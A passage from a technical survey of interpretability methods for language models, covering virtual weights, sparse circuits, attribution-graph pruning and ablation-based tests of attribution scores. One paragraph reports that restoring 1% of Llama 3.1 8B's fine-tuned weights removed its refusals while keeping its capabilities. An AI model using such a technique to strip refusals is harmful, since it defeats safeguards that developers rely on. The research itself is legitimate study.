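To see whether these examples were typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 virtual weights over a billion tokens. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes. Effectiveness separated them better, but only among the most effective weights, which were all helpful and, in each of the six groups, at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Weights of moderate effectiveness were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the least effective had almost no effect on the loss.

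Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, still small compared with the model's total loss of 3.38. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more. Most connections can therefore be ignored, but the size of their weights is a poor guide to which ones.

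The remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, far more than the original model has parameters. In a larger random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, and tens of percent had a statistically clear benefit. About 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the benefit. Even if one could find and interpret only those, the description would contain almost three times as many weights as the original model has parameters. But the 90% figure comes from adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

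Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the choice of units. Tokens may not be the right sources if the model works with groups of tokens, such as languages or parts of speech. A different set of units might need far fewer connections. Their transcoder also contained some features that responded to several unrelated things, and the model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so other small models might contain less interference. The unwanted weight from "IN" to "utions", however, doesn't depend on the transcoder, since it connects one token directly to another.

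Neither score is practical for all the weights of a large model. One alternative is to learn a ranking. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give each component a score, repeatedly draw a random number k, keep roughly the k highest-scoring components and adjust the scores to improve the result. They applied this to the changes fine-tuning had made to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. Restoring 1% of the weights to their earlier values was enough to remove the model's refusals while preserving its capabilities. Such a ranking shows which weights matter for one behaviour, so a different behaviour needs a new ranking.

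### Where the weights can be read

Virtual weights are sometimes easy to interpret without any correction. In the one-layer transformer, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights are to tokens such as "European". These large weights are also helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of weight barely changes the list.

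The addition features from earlier sections are another example. The attribution-graph team took only the 2,931 features of their 18-layer model that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. Most of the virtual weights among these made sense. For instance, features for sums ending in 5 had connections from features for several pairs of last digits that give a 5. This success depends on choosing the features by their activity first. The team generally found connections among all features hard to understand.

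A more drastic solution is to train a model to have few nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which made it harder for the model to spread one concept over many channels.

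They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the model that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data.

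The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the matching mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think it might be possible to understand the circuit without examples of the task because there are so few connections.

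The circuit for closing nested lists is harder to read this way. Its six channels have 283 connections, and other parts that the simplified account leaves out have 1,217 more. Even so, the account led to a correct prediction. The model measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and comparing the average with a threshold, so a long enough list should bring the average below the threshold. The model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

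Sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models. The method for finding circuits is also open to doubt. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the smaller circuits on most tasks tried, but also found a circuit for the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The nonsense task needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

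Some nodes also behaved differently once Drori removed the rest of the model. One circuit had no working attention pattern, although the full model relied on attention to find the name. Drori attributes these results to the search rather than to sparse training. They weaken the comparison of circuit sizes, because a small circuit may be an artifact of the search, but they don't affect the count of 41 connections, which comes from the trained weights.

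In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They collect the places in ordinary training text where each removal changes the model's predictions most, and ask another language model to write a short rule describing those places. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text and work on text that the rule-writing model hasn't seen.

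| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (ordinary) | 0.4% |

One weight in the sparse code model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". Another neuron in the same model responds to numbers, and each of its nine nonzero input weights has its own rule, such as one for single digits and another for three-digit numbers. Sparse training makes it much more likely that a weight has one describable use, but most nonzero weights still fail the test. Some of them may have a use that these rules can't express, since the rules refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning.

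## What counts as a strong or a weak contribution

A feature in a language model can have thousands of inputs, so people usually look only at the strong ones, whichever method they use to calculate contributions. "Strong" can mean that an input accounts for a large share of the total, that its term is larger than the margin, that it has a large effect on the model's final output, or just that it ranks among the top few.

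### Four standards applied to case A

To apply the third standard, suppose again that the example unit feeds an output that equals the unit's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher activations.

| Standard | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term as a share of the activation | 250% | 200% | −50% |
| Term larger than the margin of 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change in the output when the input is set to 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
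| Rank by size of term | 1 | 2 | 3 |

x₃ is the weakest input by all four standards, but the standards can easily disagree. If the unit's outgoing weight were zero, every input would be weak by the third standard and as strong as before by the others. In the earlier version that passes z on only when z is above 2.5, x₃ still ranks last, yet it is the only input whose removal alone turns the unit on.

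Comparing a positive term with the margin shows whether removing that input would turn an active unit off. For a ReLU, the activation changes little at this cutoff. Removing a term of 1.9 in case A would leave an activation of 0.1, which is hardly different from 0. The cutoff matters more for the JumpReLU version of the example, which has an activation of 8 and the same margin. Removing a term of 1.9 would leave 6.1, but removing a term of 2.1 would leave 0. The comparison also misses redundant inputs. The step unit with a threshold of 2 has a margin of 6 in case A, so neither the term of 5 nor the term of 4 counts as strong, though their sum exceeds the margin.

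Rank is the easiest standard to apply but the least informative, because it ignores how much the terms differ. For example, x₁ and x₂ would still rank first and second if their terms were 5 and 1.01.

### Shares when terms cancel

The shares in the table exceed 100% because the terms partly cancel. The bias has a share of −300%, which brings the total to 100%. These shares are correct, but their size depends mostly on how much cancels. If x₃ rose to 2.9, z would fall to 0.1 and the share of x₁ would rise from 250% to 5,000%, although its term would still be 5. In the JumpReLU version, which has no bias to cancel, the share of x₁ is 62.5%. Because shares depend so much on cancellation, they are hard to compare between units or between two cases for the same unit.

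A common remedy is to take absolute values and divide by their sum. No share can then exceed 100%, but the results depend on what one does with the bias and the negative terms:

| Way of calculating shares in case A | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of z | 250% | 200% | −50% | −300% |
| Absolute values, with the bias | 31% | 25% | 6% | 38% |
| Absolute values, without the bias | 50% | 40% | 10% | – |
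| Negative terms set to zero | 56% | 44% | 0% | – |

The third row doesn't show that x₃'s contribution was negative. Absolute values also hide cancellation between inputs. If two inputs add 100 and −100 and a third adds 2, the first two have shares of 49.5% each and the third has 1%. If the first two contributions always grow and shrink together, they cancel, and the third input determines whether the unit is on despite its 1% share.

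### Strong for which output?

An input with a small share can also determine which of two outputs a model produces. Hanna and Ameisen measured how much of the prompt's influence on the output passes through Qwen-3's features for a planned word, such as "accountant". The proportion was small even when the model correctly chose "an" over "a", yet setting these features to zero in those cases lowered the probability of "an". The proportion is probably small because most of the influence passes through features that respond when an article is needed and promote both "a" and "an".

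Suppose those general features add 10 to the scores of both words, something else adds 0.5 to "a", and the "accountant" feature adds 1 to "an". "An" wins by 11 to 10.5. The "accountant" feature supplies only 9% of the winning score, but "a" would win without it. If we explain the difference between the two scores instead, the shared 10 cancels and the "accountant" feature makes the largest contribution.

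A feature can contribute strongly to one target and weakly to another. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) built two attribution graphs for each prompt, one for the next token, as is usual, and one for the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the residual stream. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the probe's graph lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the next-token graph changed the token every time and moved the probe score by less than 1.

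Palit and colleagues removed features that were in only one of the two graphs, so some separation is expected. Many features were in both, and removing those affected both targets. The separation was also weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's own features changed the next token in 25% of cases. Still, the toxicity result shows that a feature can be essential for one target and almost irrelevant to another in the same case.

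### Pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues reduce it to a readable size in four steps:

1. Add up the influence along all paths with the earlier formula, (I − N)⁻¹ − I, where N holds the rescaled absolute edges. (They mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to absolute values.)
2. Score each node by its influence on the possible next tokens, weighting each token by its probability.
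3. Rank the nodes by score and keep those at the top until they account for about 80% of the total.
4. Score each edge between the remaining nodes by multiplying its rescaled value by the score of the node it leads to. Keep the top edges that account for about 98% of the total.

The cutoff in step 3 can drop an input that the unit needs. In the JumpReLU version of the example, suppose the three inputs are features with nothing upstream, and the unit is the only source for an output token. The unit's score is 1, and the inputs' scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The total is 2, so the running percentages are 50% for the unit, 75% with x₁, 95% with x₂ and 100% with x₃. An 80% cutoff keeps the unit and x₁ but drops x₂. The pruned graph would make it look as if x₁ turned the unit on by itself, although the unit would be off without x₂.

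With the default settings, pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and leaves about one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of other node cutoffs on the graph for an acronym prompt. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the most influential nodes the graph accounts for, counting pruned nodes as errors. (It is unrelated to completeness in the sense of contributions adding up to the activation.)

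| Node cutoff | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the cutoff from 95% to 90% reduces the score by about 0.0004 for each node removed. The next step reduces it by 0.0016 per node and the last one by 0.0043. The loss per node rises steadily, with no obvious place to stop. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their "choice of thresholds is arbitrary". They picked the values by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read.

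### A minimum score for each neuron

Arora and colleagues instead set a minimum contribution that each neuron must meet. To explain an answer by the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they add up the model's logits for the five most likely next tokens, use RelP to calculate each neuron's contribution to this sum, and keep every neuron that contributes at least 0.5% of it. Contributions are signed, so this excludes any neuron that lowers the sum, however large its effect.

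For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons passed the 0.5% threshold, so together they account for at least 128% of the sum. The total can exceed 100% because other neurons have negative contributions, and because an early neuron's score includes its effects through later neurons, which can count the same part of the output several times.

Adding the same constant to every logit also changes the cutoff, even though it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For example, adding 10 to each logit would increase the sum by 50 and so raise the minimum contribution by 0.25.

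For the connections between neurons, Arora and colleagues calculate an "attribution flow", which measures how much of the output passes from a source neuron s through a target neuron t:

flow from s to t = (edge from s to t ÷ activation of t) × contribution of t to the output

Dividing a source's edge by the target's activation gives the source's share of that activation, and multiplying this share by the target's contribution to the output gives the flow, in units of output. The sign is also correct when the target's activation is negative. For example, if a neuron has an activation of −2 and contributes +4 to the output, a source with an edge of −1 has a flow of (−1 / −2) × 4 = +2. The flow is positive because the source makes the activation more negative, which increases the output.

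The shares in this formula are fractions of the activation, so cancellation affects them as before. If the example unit contributed 4 to an output in case A, the flows from its inputs would be 10, 8 and −2. Llama's neurons have no biases, so the flows from all sources into a neuron do add up to its contribution. But when large positive and negative edges cancel, individual flows can be much larger than the neuron's contribution.

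Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. From the 257 neurons, they picked out 23 by hand because their descriptions were particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They had also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. When they scaled the activations of one group at a time, five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction, so most of the groups matter. But the final selection depended on how easy the neurons were to describe, so a stronger neuron with an unclear description could have been left out.

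### Is there a natural boundary?

These cutoffs would matter less if contributions fell into two separate groups, as the N-of-M method roughly assumes. In Towell and Shavlik's example, unit Z has three weights near 6.1, four near 1.1 and nothing in between, so any cutoff from 2 to 5 gives the same result.

This is weak evidence about networks in general. Towell and Shavlik built their networks from rules, giving large starting weights to the links that the rules required and small ones to the rest, so a gap existed before training began. They also note that training doesn't naturally group the weights, so their method groups them using a minimum distance that the user sets. Even in their trained networks, the groups could be close together. In one rule from the promoter network, the positive groups have weights of 5.0, 3.1, 1.9 and 1.5, and no gap clearly separates strong from weak.

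The small transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* had no such structure built in. The effectiveness of the weights from the token "IN" to the logits varies by ten orders of magnitude, and the median is about 10,000 times lower than the maximum. Yet the distribution has a single hump, with no gap between effective and ineffective weights. The number of weights that count as strong therefore depends heavily on the cutoff. Keeping 90% of the total benefit takes the 2.4% of weights mentioned earlier, but keeping 99% takes 13.6%. This is only one small model, and effectiveness is an average over many cases, so a single case might still have a clear gap. Still, its weights are better evidence about ordinary networks than weights that started out in two groups.

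Statistical tests don't supply a boundary either. With a billion tokens of data, a weight's benefit can be clearly above zero but far too small to matter. Turner and colleagues therefore also count how many weights exceed various minimum effects. One of these minimums is an equal share of the total benefit. All the weights together lower the loss by 4.94 nats compared with guessing uniformly, which is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats for each of the 331 million weights. In case A, an equal share of the activation would be 0.67, so by integrated gradients x₁ (1.25) and x₂ (1.00) would be strong. The drawback is that adding inputs that do nothing lowers the threshold for all the others.

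A boundary between real weights and interference may exist in some conditions. Olah and colleagues had to choose one when they tested methods that need little computation to tell the two apart in a toy model. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. But in a fully trained toy model whose features were each active only about once in a thousand cases, the interference weights seemed to have an upper limit on their size. If real weights lie above such a limit, size alone could separate them from interference, though the overlap that Olah and colleagues saw in a real language model suggests that this isn't usually the case.

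We can also measure how unequal the contributions are without dividing them into strong and weak. Palit and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. It is half the average difference between two randomly drawn contributions, divided by the mean contribution. For three inputs, it ranges from 0 when all contribute equally to 0.67 when one contributes everything. Shares of 50%, 40% and 10% give 0.27. In their toxicity graphs, influence was more concentrated at the layers where the probe was more accurate.

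### Many weak inputs

Suppose a unit with a threshold of 6 has one strong input that adds 5 and 200 weak inputs that add 0.05 each. Together, the weak inputs add 10, so the weighted sum is 15. Removing the strong input lowers the sum to 10 and the unit stays on, but removing all the weak inputs lowers it to 5 and the unit turns off.

For this unit, a minimum of 0.5% of the total is 0.075, which keeps the strong input but drops the 200 others, which together contribute two-thirds of the total. Keeping the top ten retains the strong input and nine of the others, chosen arbitrarily. A cumulative cutoff of 80% keeps the strong input and 140 weak ones. This represents the unit much better, but the list is long, and the choice of which 60 to leave out is still arbitrary.

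Units like this may be common. Odense and d'Avila Garcez could find no accurate short rules for some layers, and suspected this was because many inputs each had a weak effect. Ameisen and colleagues often find many features with similar roles in one graph, and describe a single feature as a partial contributor to a larger mechanism. In their "DAG" example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts, but all that matters for the acronym is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues group such features into a "supernode", which they treat as one unit. They do this by hand because no automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

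An input's strength depends partly on how finely we divide the model. If we split a feature with a 0.8% share into two that are always active together, each with a 0.4% share, both fall below a 0.5% cutoff, although the unit they feed behaves exactly as before. Arora and colleagues list this kind of splitting among the known problems with learned features. Because of it, two transcoders for the same model can give different numbers of strong inputs.

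## Which measures predict the effect of an intervention

When two methods disagree about which units matter, researchers can change those units in a trained model and check which method's scores predicted the effect. These experiments show clear differences between some methods, but nearly all of them measure the effect on the model's output, so they are only indirect evidence about an input's contribution to a single unit.

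### Two ways of testing scores

The simpler test is to change one component at a time and correlate the scores with the measured effects. In case A, the weighted terms of 5, 4 and −1 have a correlation of 0.99 with the zero-ablation effects of 2, 2 and −1, although the first term is 2.5 times its effect. Scores can therefore correlate highly with the effects and still be the wrong size.

The other test treats the highest-scoring components as a circuit and checks how much of the model's behaviour depends on them. Let m be the quantity of interest, such as the difference between the logits of two words. Its value is m(all) in the intact model, m(C) after ablating everything outside the circuit, m(rest) after ablating the circuit itself, and m(none) after ablating everything. Then

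circuit faithfulness = [m(C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

circuit completeness = [m(rest) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (The second name is confusing, because lower is better and the measure has nothing to do with contributions adding up to the activation.) Here are both measures for two possible circuits in case A, using zero ablation:

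| Circuit | Measure | ReLU, threshold 6 | Step, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | Faithfulness | 0 | 1 |
| {x₁} | Completeness | 0 | 1 |
| {x₁, x₂} | Faithfulness | 1.5 | 1 |
| {x₁, x₂} | Completeness | 0 | 0 |

Both units respond to x₂, so {x₁} omits a relevant input for each. Only faithfulness detects the omission in the ReLU unit, which needs both inputs, and only completeness detects it in the step unit, which either input can activate. The faithfulness of 1.5 arises because leaving out x₃ raises the activation from 2 to 3, so a faithfulness above 1 is also an error.

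### Changing one component at a time

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching (the derivative shortcut) with RelP on the name task, in which a model has to continue "John gave a drink to" with the other person's name. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. They then replaced parts of the model's activity on one prompt with the values from the other, and measured how the difference between the two names' logits changed. The table gives each method's correlation with these true effects, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

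| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
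| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

The widest gap in the table is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching had almost no correlation with the effects (0.006) and RelP had a correlation of 0.956. RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but for attention outputs its lead was at most 0.032 in five of the eight models, and in GPT-2 Small it was slightly behind. Both methods did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. RelP's best correlation on that model was 0.622, so its scores account for less than 40% of the variation in the effects.

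In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, RelP differed from attribution patching only in holding the normalization factors fixed and using a frozen slope for the activation function instead of the true derivative. Attention kept its ordinary derivatives, which may be why the gains for attention were small. The results therefore support freezing for predicting fairly large changes, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the activation function and how much from normalization.

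### Keeping only the highest-scoring neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whole circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have", not "has". They ranked units using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns. They then kept the top-ranked units, set the rest to their average values and measured the model's preference for the right verb on 40 new pairs.

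With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, even though it used ten backward passes to RelP's one. Computing the scores from single sentences with a baseline of zero, without the contrasting sentence, gave the same ranking.

The choice of units made a bigger difference than the choice of method. Some earlier studies scored the coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer writes to the residual stream, instead of neuron activations. When both were scored with integrated gradients, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller. This makes sense if, as discussed earlier, the coordinates of the stream have no particular meaning.

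RelP did not always outperform integrated gradients either. In Llama, RelP did not improve circuits made of sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that the two methods produced about equally faithful circuits of such features, so RelP's main benefit there was speed.

### Circuits of larger components

The differences shrink further for attention heads and whole MLP layers. Arora and colleagues also ran Llama 3.1 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which looks for circuits of these larger components. The benchmark measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower scores are better. These are some of the results:

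| Method | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, changing the case gradually | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, changing the activations gradually | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP only tied with attribution patching on average, and both versions of integrated gradients did worse than a single derivative. In GPT-2 Small, however, Zhang and colleagues found that averaging derivatives did help. They removed 97.5% of the connections between the model's heads and MLP layers, and measured how much of its performance the remaining circuit kept:

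| Method | Name task | Year task |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 56.9% | 96.3% |
| EAP-IG, straight path | 62.4% | 97.6% |
| EAP-GP, adaptive path | 80.1% | 99.8% |

In the year task, a model gets text saying that something lasted "from the year 1352 to the year 13" and has to complete the second year so that it is later than the first. All three methods did so well that there was little room for improvement. The gap was also small on a gender bias task, where EAP-GP scored 92.7% and EAP-IG 90.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these tasks rely on direct associations, while the name task requires several steps.

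Some of the differences may come from how the researchers turned scores into circuits. When they removed at least 99% of the connections, EAP's faithfulness fell to zero on some tasks, partly because many of the connections they selected using its scores started from heads with no incoming connections left. The procedure deletes such heads, and in the end nothing remained. This could have happened even if EAP's scores for individual connections were fairly accurate.

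### Connections between units

An input contributes to a unit through one connection, so tests of connections between single units are the most relevant here. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in Llama, which have up to 500,000 connections among them. They ranked the connections by the attribution flow defined earlier, kept the strongest, and dropped neurons that had lost all their incoming or all their outgoing connections.

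They calculated the flows in three ways, using RelP for direct effects, RelP for total effects, and integrated gradients. Direct effects did best. They gave a faithfulness of more than 80% with about 100,000 connections. (Arora and colleagues call this 10% of the candidates, but it is 20% of 500,000.)

This result favours the kind of contribution that an attribution graph records, but less strongly than it seems to. The experiment measured the model's preference for a verb, not the activation of the target neuron. The evaluation formula also describes ablating whole neurons rather than cutting individual connections. If the experiment followed that formula, it shows that direct effects are good for deciding which neurons to keep, but a score could do that well while giving the wrong size for most connections.

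Ameisen and colleagues ablated one transcoder feature, recorded the change in another, and compared this change with the first feature's influence on the second in the attribution graph. Over 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, was 0.72. The graph is therefore a useful guide to which features will respond most. However, influence adds up direct and indirect paths and ignores signs, so the result doesn't test the size or sign of any single edge.

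They also tested whether the model that the graph describes responds to changes the way the original does. They made the same change in both and compared the effects at later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and this similarity fell with each further layer.

Ameisen and colleagues compare their replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The edges add up exactly in the case being explained, but an intervention can change the attention patterns, normalization and set of active features.

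### Rankings that disagree but perform alike

Methods can also agree about the most important units and disagree about the rest. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia-1B learns to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". They used RelP to suggest which neurons matter, and then tested those neurons by intervention. To check their choices, they compared several rankings of the neurons:

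| Scores compared | Shared neurons in the top 50 | Shared neurons in the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| RelP with a baseline of zero, and with the other sentence as the baseline | 50 | 944 |
| RelP and integrated gradients | 44 | – |
| Direct effects and total effects | 42 | 356 |

The baseline hardly mattered for this task. Counting indirect effects made little difference at the top of the ranking but a large difference lower down.

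Yao and colleagues use two measures for the interventions. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they set the chosen neurons to their average values. Sufficiency is how far the model moves towards the other verb when they give those neurons their values from the other sentence. The results below are for the fully trained model. The first row includes the attention heads that carry the signal, and the second gives the share of the neurons' added effect that came from the top 16 alone.

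| Neurons changed | Direct effects: necessity / sufficiency | Total effects: necessity / sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,024 | 97.6% / 98.7% | 94.9% / 94.9% |
| Top 16 | 51.7% / 64.6% | 54.9% / 66.3% |

The two lists of 1,024 neurons share only about a third of their members, yet they perform almost equally well because the neurons near the top of both lists produce much of the effect. All 18 neurons in the researchers' final circuit were among the top 35 by direct effects, by total effects and by integrated gradients. Intervening on the whole list is therefore a poor test of whether a method has ranked the weaker neurons correctly.

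How much a short list of neurons can explain also depends on how far the model has been trained. After less than 2% of its training, Pythia-1B got 99% of the sentence pairs right, but the top 16 neurons by direct effects accounted for only 12% of the added necessity and 18% of the added sufficiency. Reaching 50% on both measures took about 555 neurons at the subject of the sentence at that stage, and about 31 by the end of training. The good results for short lists may therefore not extend to behaviours that depend on many weak inputs.

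### Contributions compared with activations

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) made a more basic comparison, between a unit's contribution and its activation. They studied ResNet-50, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, and used integrated gradients to calculate how much each channel (or filter) contributed to the score of the predicted class. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions to find groups of channels that tended to contribute together, and another autoencoder on the channels' activations for comparison.

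The experiments removed either the main channels of the group most closely associated with each class or all the other channels. With groups based on contributions, removing fewer channels was enough to stop the network recognising a class, and keeping only the main channels preserved recognition more reliably. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on other classes largely unchanged.

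The effects were weaker in ViT-B, an image transformer. Removing an entire MLP or attention layer lowered performance by only about 10%, which limits the effect of removing any subset of its channels. Choosing channels by contribution still worked better than choosing them by activation. In the deeper half of the network, removing residual-stream channels chosen by activation hurt other classes more than the intended one. Melander and colleagues suggest that some channels represent a class while suppressing it in the output. Input x₃ of the example unit is a simple version of this, since in case A it is as active as the other inputs but lowers the unit's activation.

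These results are a good reason not to rank units by activation alone. They don't help in choosing between integrated gradients and other definitions of a contribution, because the experiments did not compare these definitions by ablation.

### The circularity of judging methods by ablation

On the second of the four views, a contribution is the effect of changing an input. An ablation test therefore assumes that view. That suits attribution patching and RelP, which are meant to estimate the effects of interventions with little compute, but it is a problem for a method with another aim, such as dividing the activation into shares. In case A of the step unit with a threshold of 2, removing any single input has no effect. A test based on single ablations would therefore count the Shapley values of 1/2 for x₁ and x₂ as errors, even though they correctly reflect that the two inputs together account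 for the activation.

Sarpong and Commey discuss a measure called infidelity that makes the problem easy to see. One subtracts a change I from the inputs, uses the contributions c to predict how much the activation will fall, and squares the error:

infidelity = average of [(I₁c₁ + I₂c₂ + … + Iₙcₙ) − (a(x) − a(x − I))]²

The average runs over whatever changes the tester chooses to make. For a given choice, one can usually work out which contributions would get the best possible score, using the same mathematics as linear regression. Here are the best contributions for case A under four choices:

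| Changes used in the test | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small changes to each input | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Setting one input at a time to zero | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Setting a random subset of the inputs to zero | 1.38 | 1.38 | −0.13 |
| Setting all the inputs to zero | Any three numbers that sum to 2 | | |

The choice of test largely determines which method scores best. The first test favours the derivatives, which here equal the weighted terms, and the second favours single ablations. The third doesn't exactly match any of the methods discussed so far. The last gives a perfect score to every method that satisfies completeness with a baseline of zero.

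Circuit tests avoid part of this problem because they change many components at once, so they can detect redundancy. But they are biased toward the fourth view. They keep a set of components and check whether the output is preserved, which is close to testing whether the set is sufficient. This test is less strict than a formal sufficient reason because it tries only one replacement value for everything outside the set. A method can also do well on it by ranking the right components highest, whatever values it assigns them.

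Sarpong and Commey report that popular measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly with one another, and that the method that ranks highest on one often ranks lowest on another. They recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree. They also describe a test that removes the highest-scoring inputs from the data and trains a new model without them. This avoids testing a model on cases unlike its training data, but it takes a lot of compute, and the new model may use the remaining inputs differently from the original.

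### Networks with known mechanisms

One solution is to test methods on a network whose mechanism is already known. Sarpong and Commey describe one approach, in which researchers plant a shortcut in the training text, such as a word that reveals the right answer. They confirm that the trained model relies on the word, then check whether a method ranks it near the top. The simulated DNA sequences described earlier allow a similar test. Shrikumar and colleagues knew that both protein patterns mattered, so they could tell that a method was wrong when it gave one of the patterns no credit.

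Planting a pattern in the data, such as a word that can serve as a shortcut, lets us check a scoring method against an answer that doesn't depend on the method's own definition of a contribution. However, that answer is about the data, not the inputs of a hidden unit, and confirming that the model uses the shortcut usually requires changing the text and watching the output. We also know only that the word should rank highly, not how large its contribution should be.

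Researchers can also compare a method's results with a circuit already worked out by hand. Zhang and colleagues did this for two of their tasks. On the year task, EAP-GP matched the known circuit better than EAP and EAP-IG did. On the name task, where EAP-GP had led by nearly 18 percentage points in faithfulness, all three methods matched the known circuit about equally well. This could mean that the higher faithfulness came from something other than finding the right parts, but the known circuit also leaves the role of the MLP layers unclear. Researchers find such circuits partly by intervening on the model, so this comparison is still partly circular.

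The example unit doesn't have these difficulties, because we know its weights, its bias and its activation for every possible case. We can therefore reject any method that credits an input whose weight is zero, or that fails to predict the interventions it is meant to predict. But we can't use the unit to decide between integrated gradients and the Shapley value, which disagreed earlier over x₁ and x₂.
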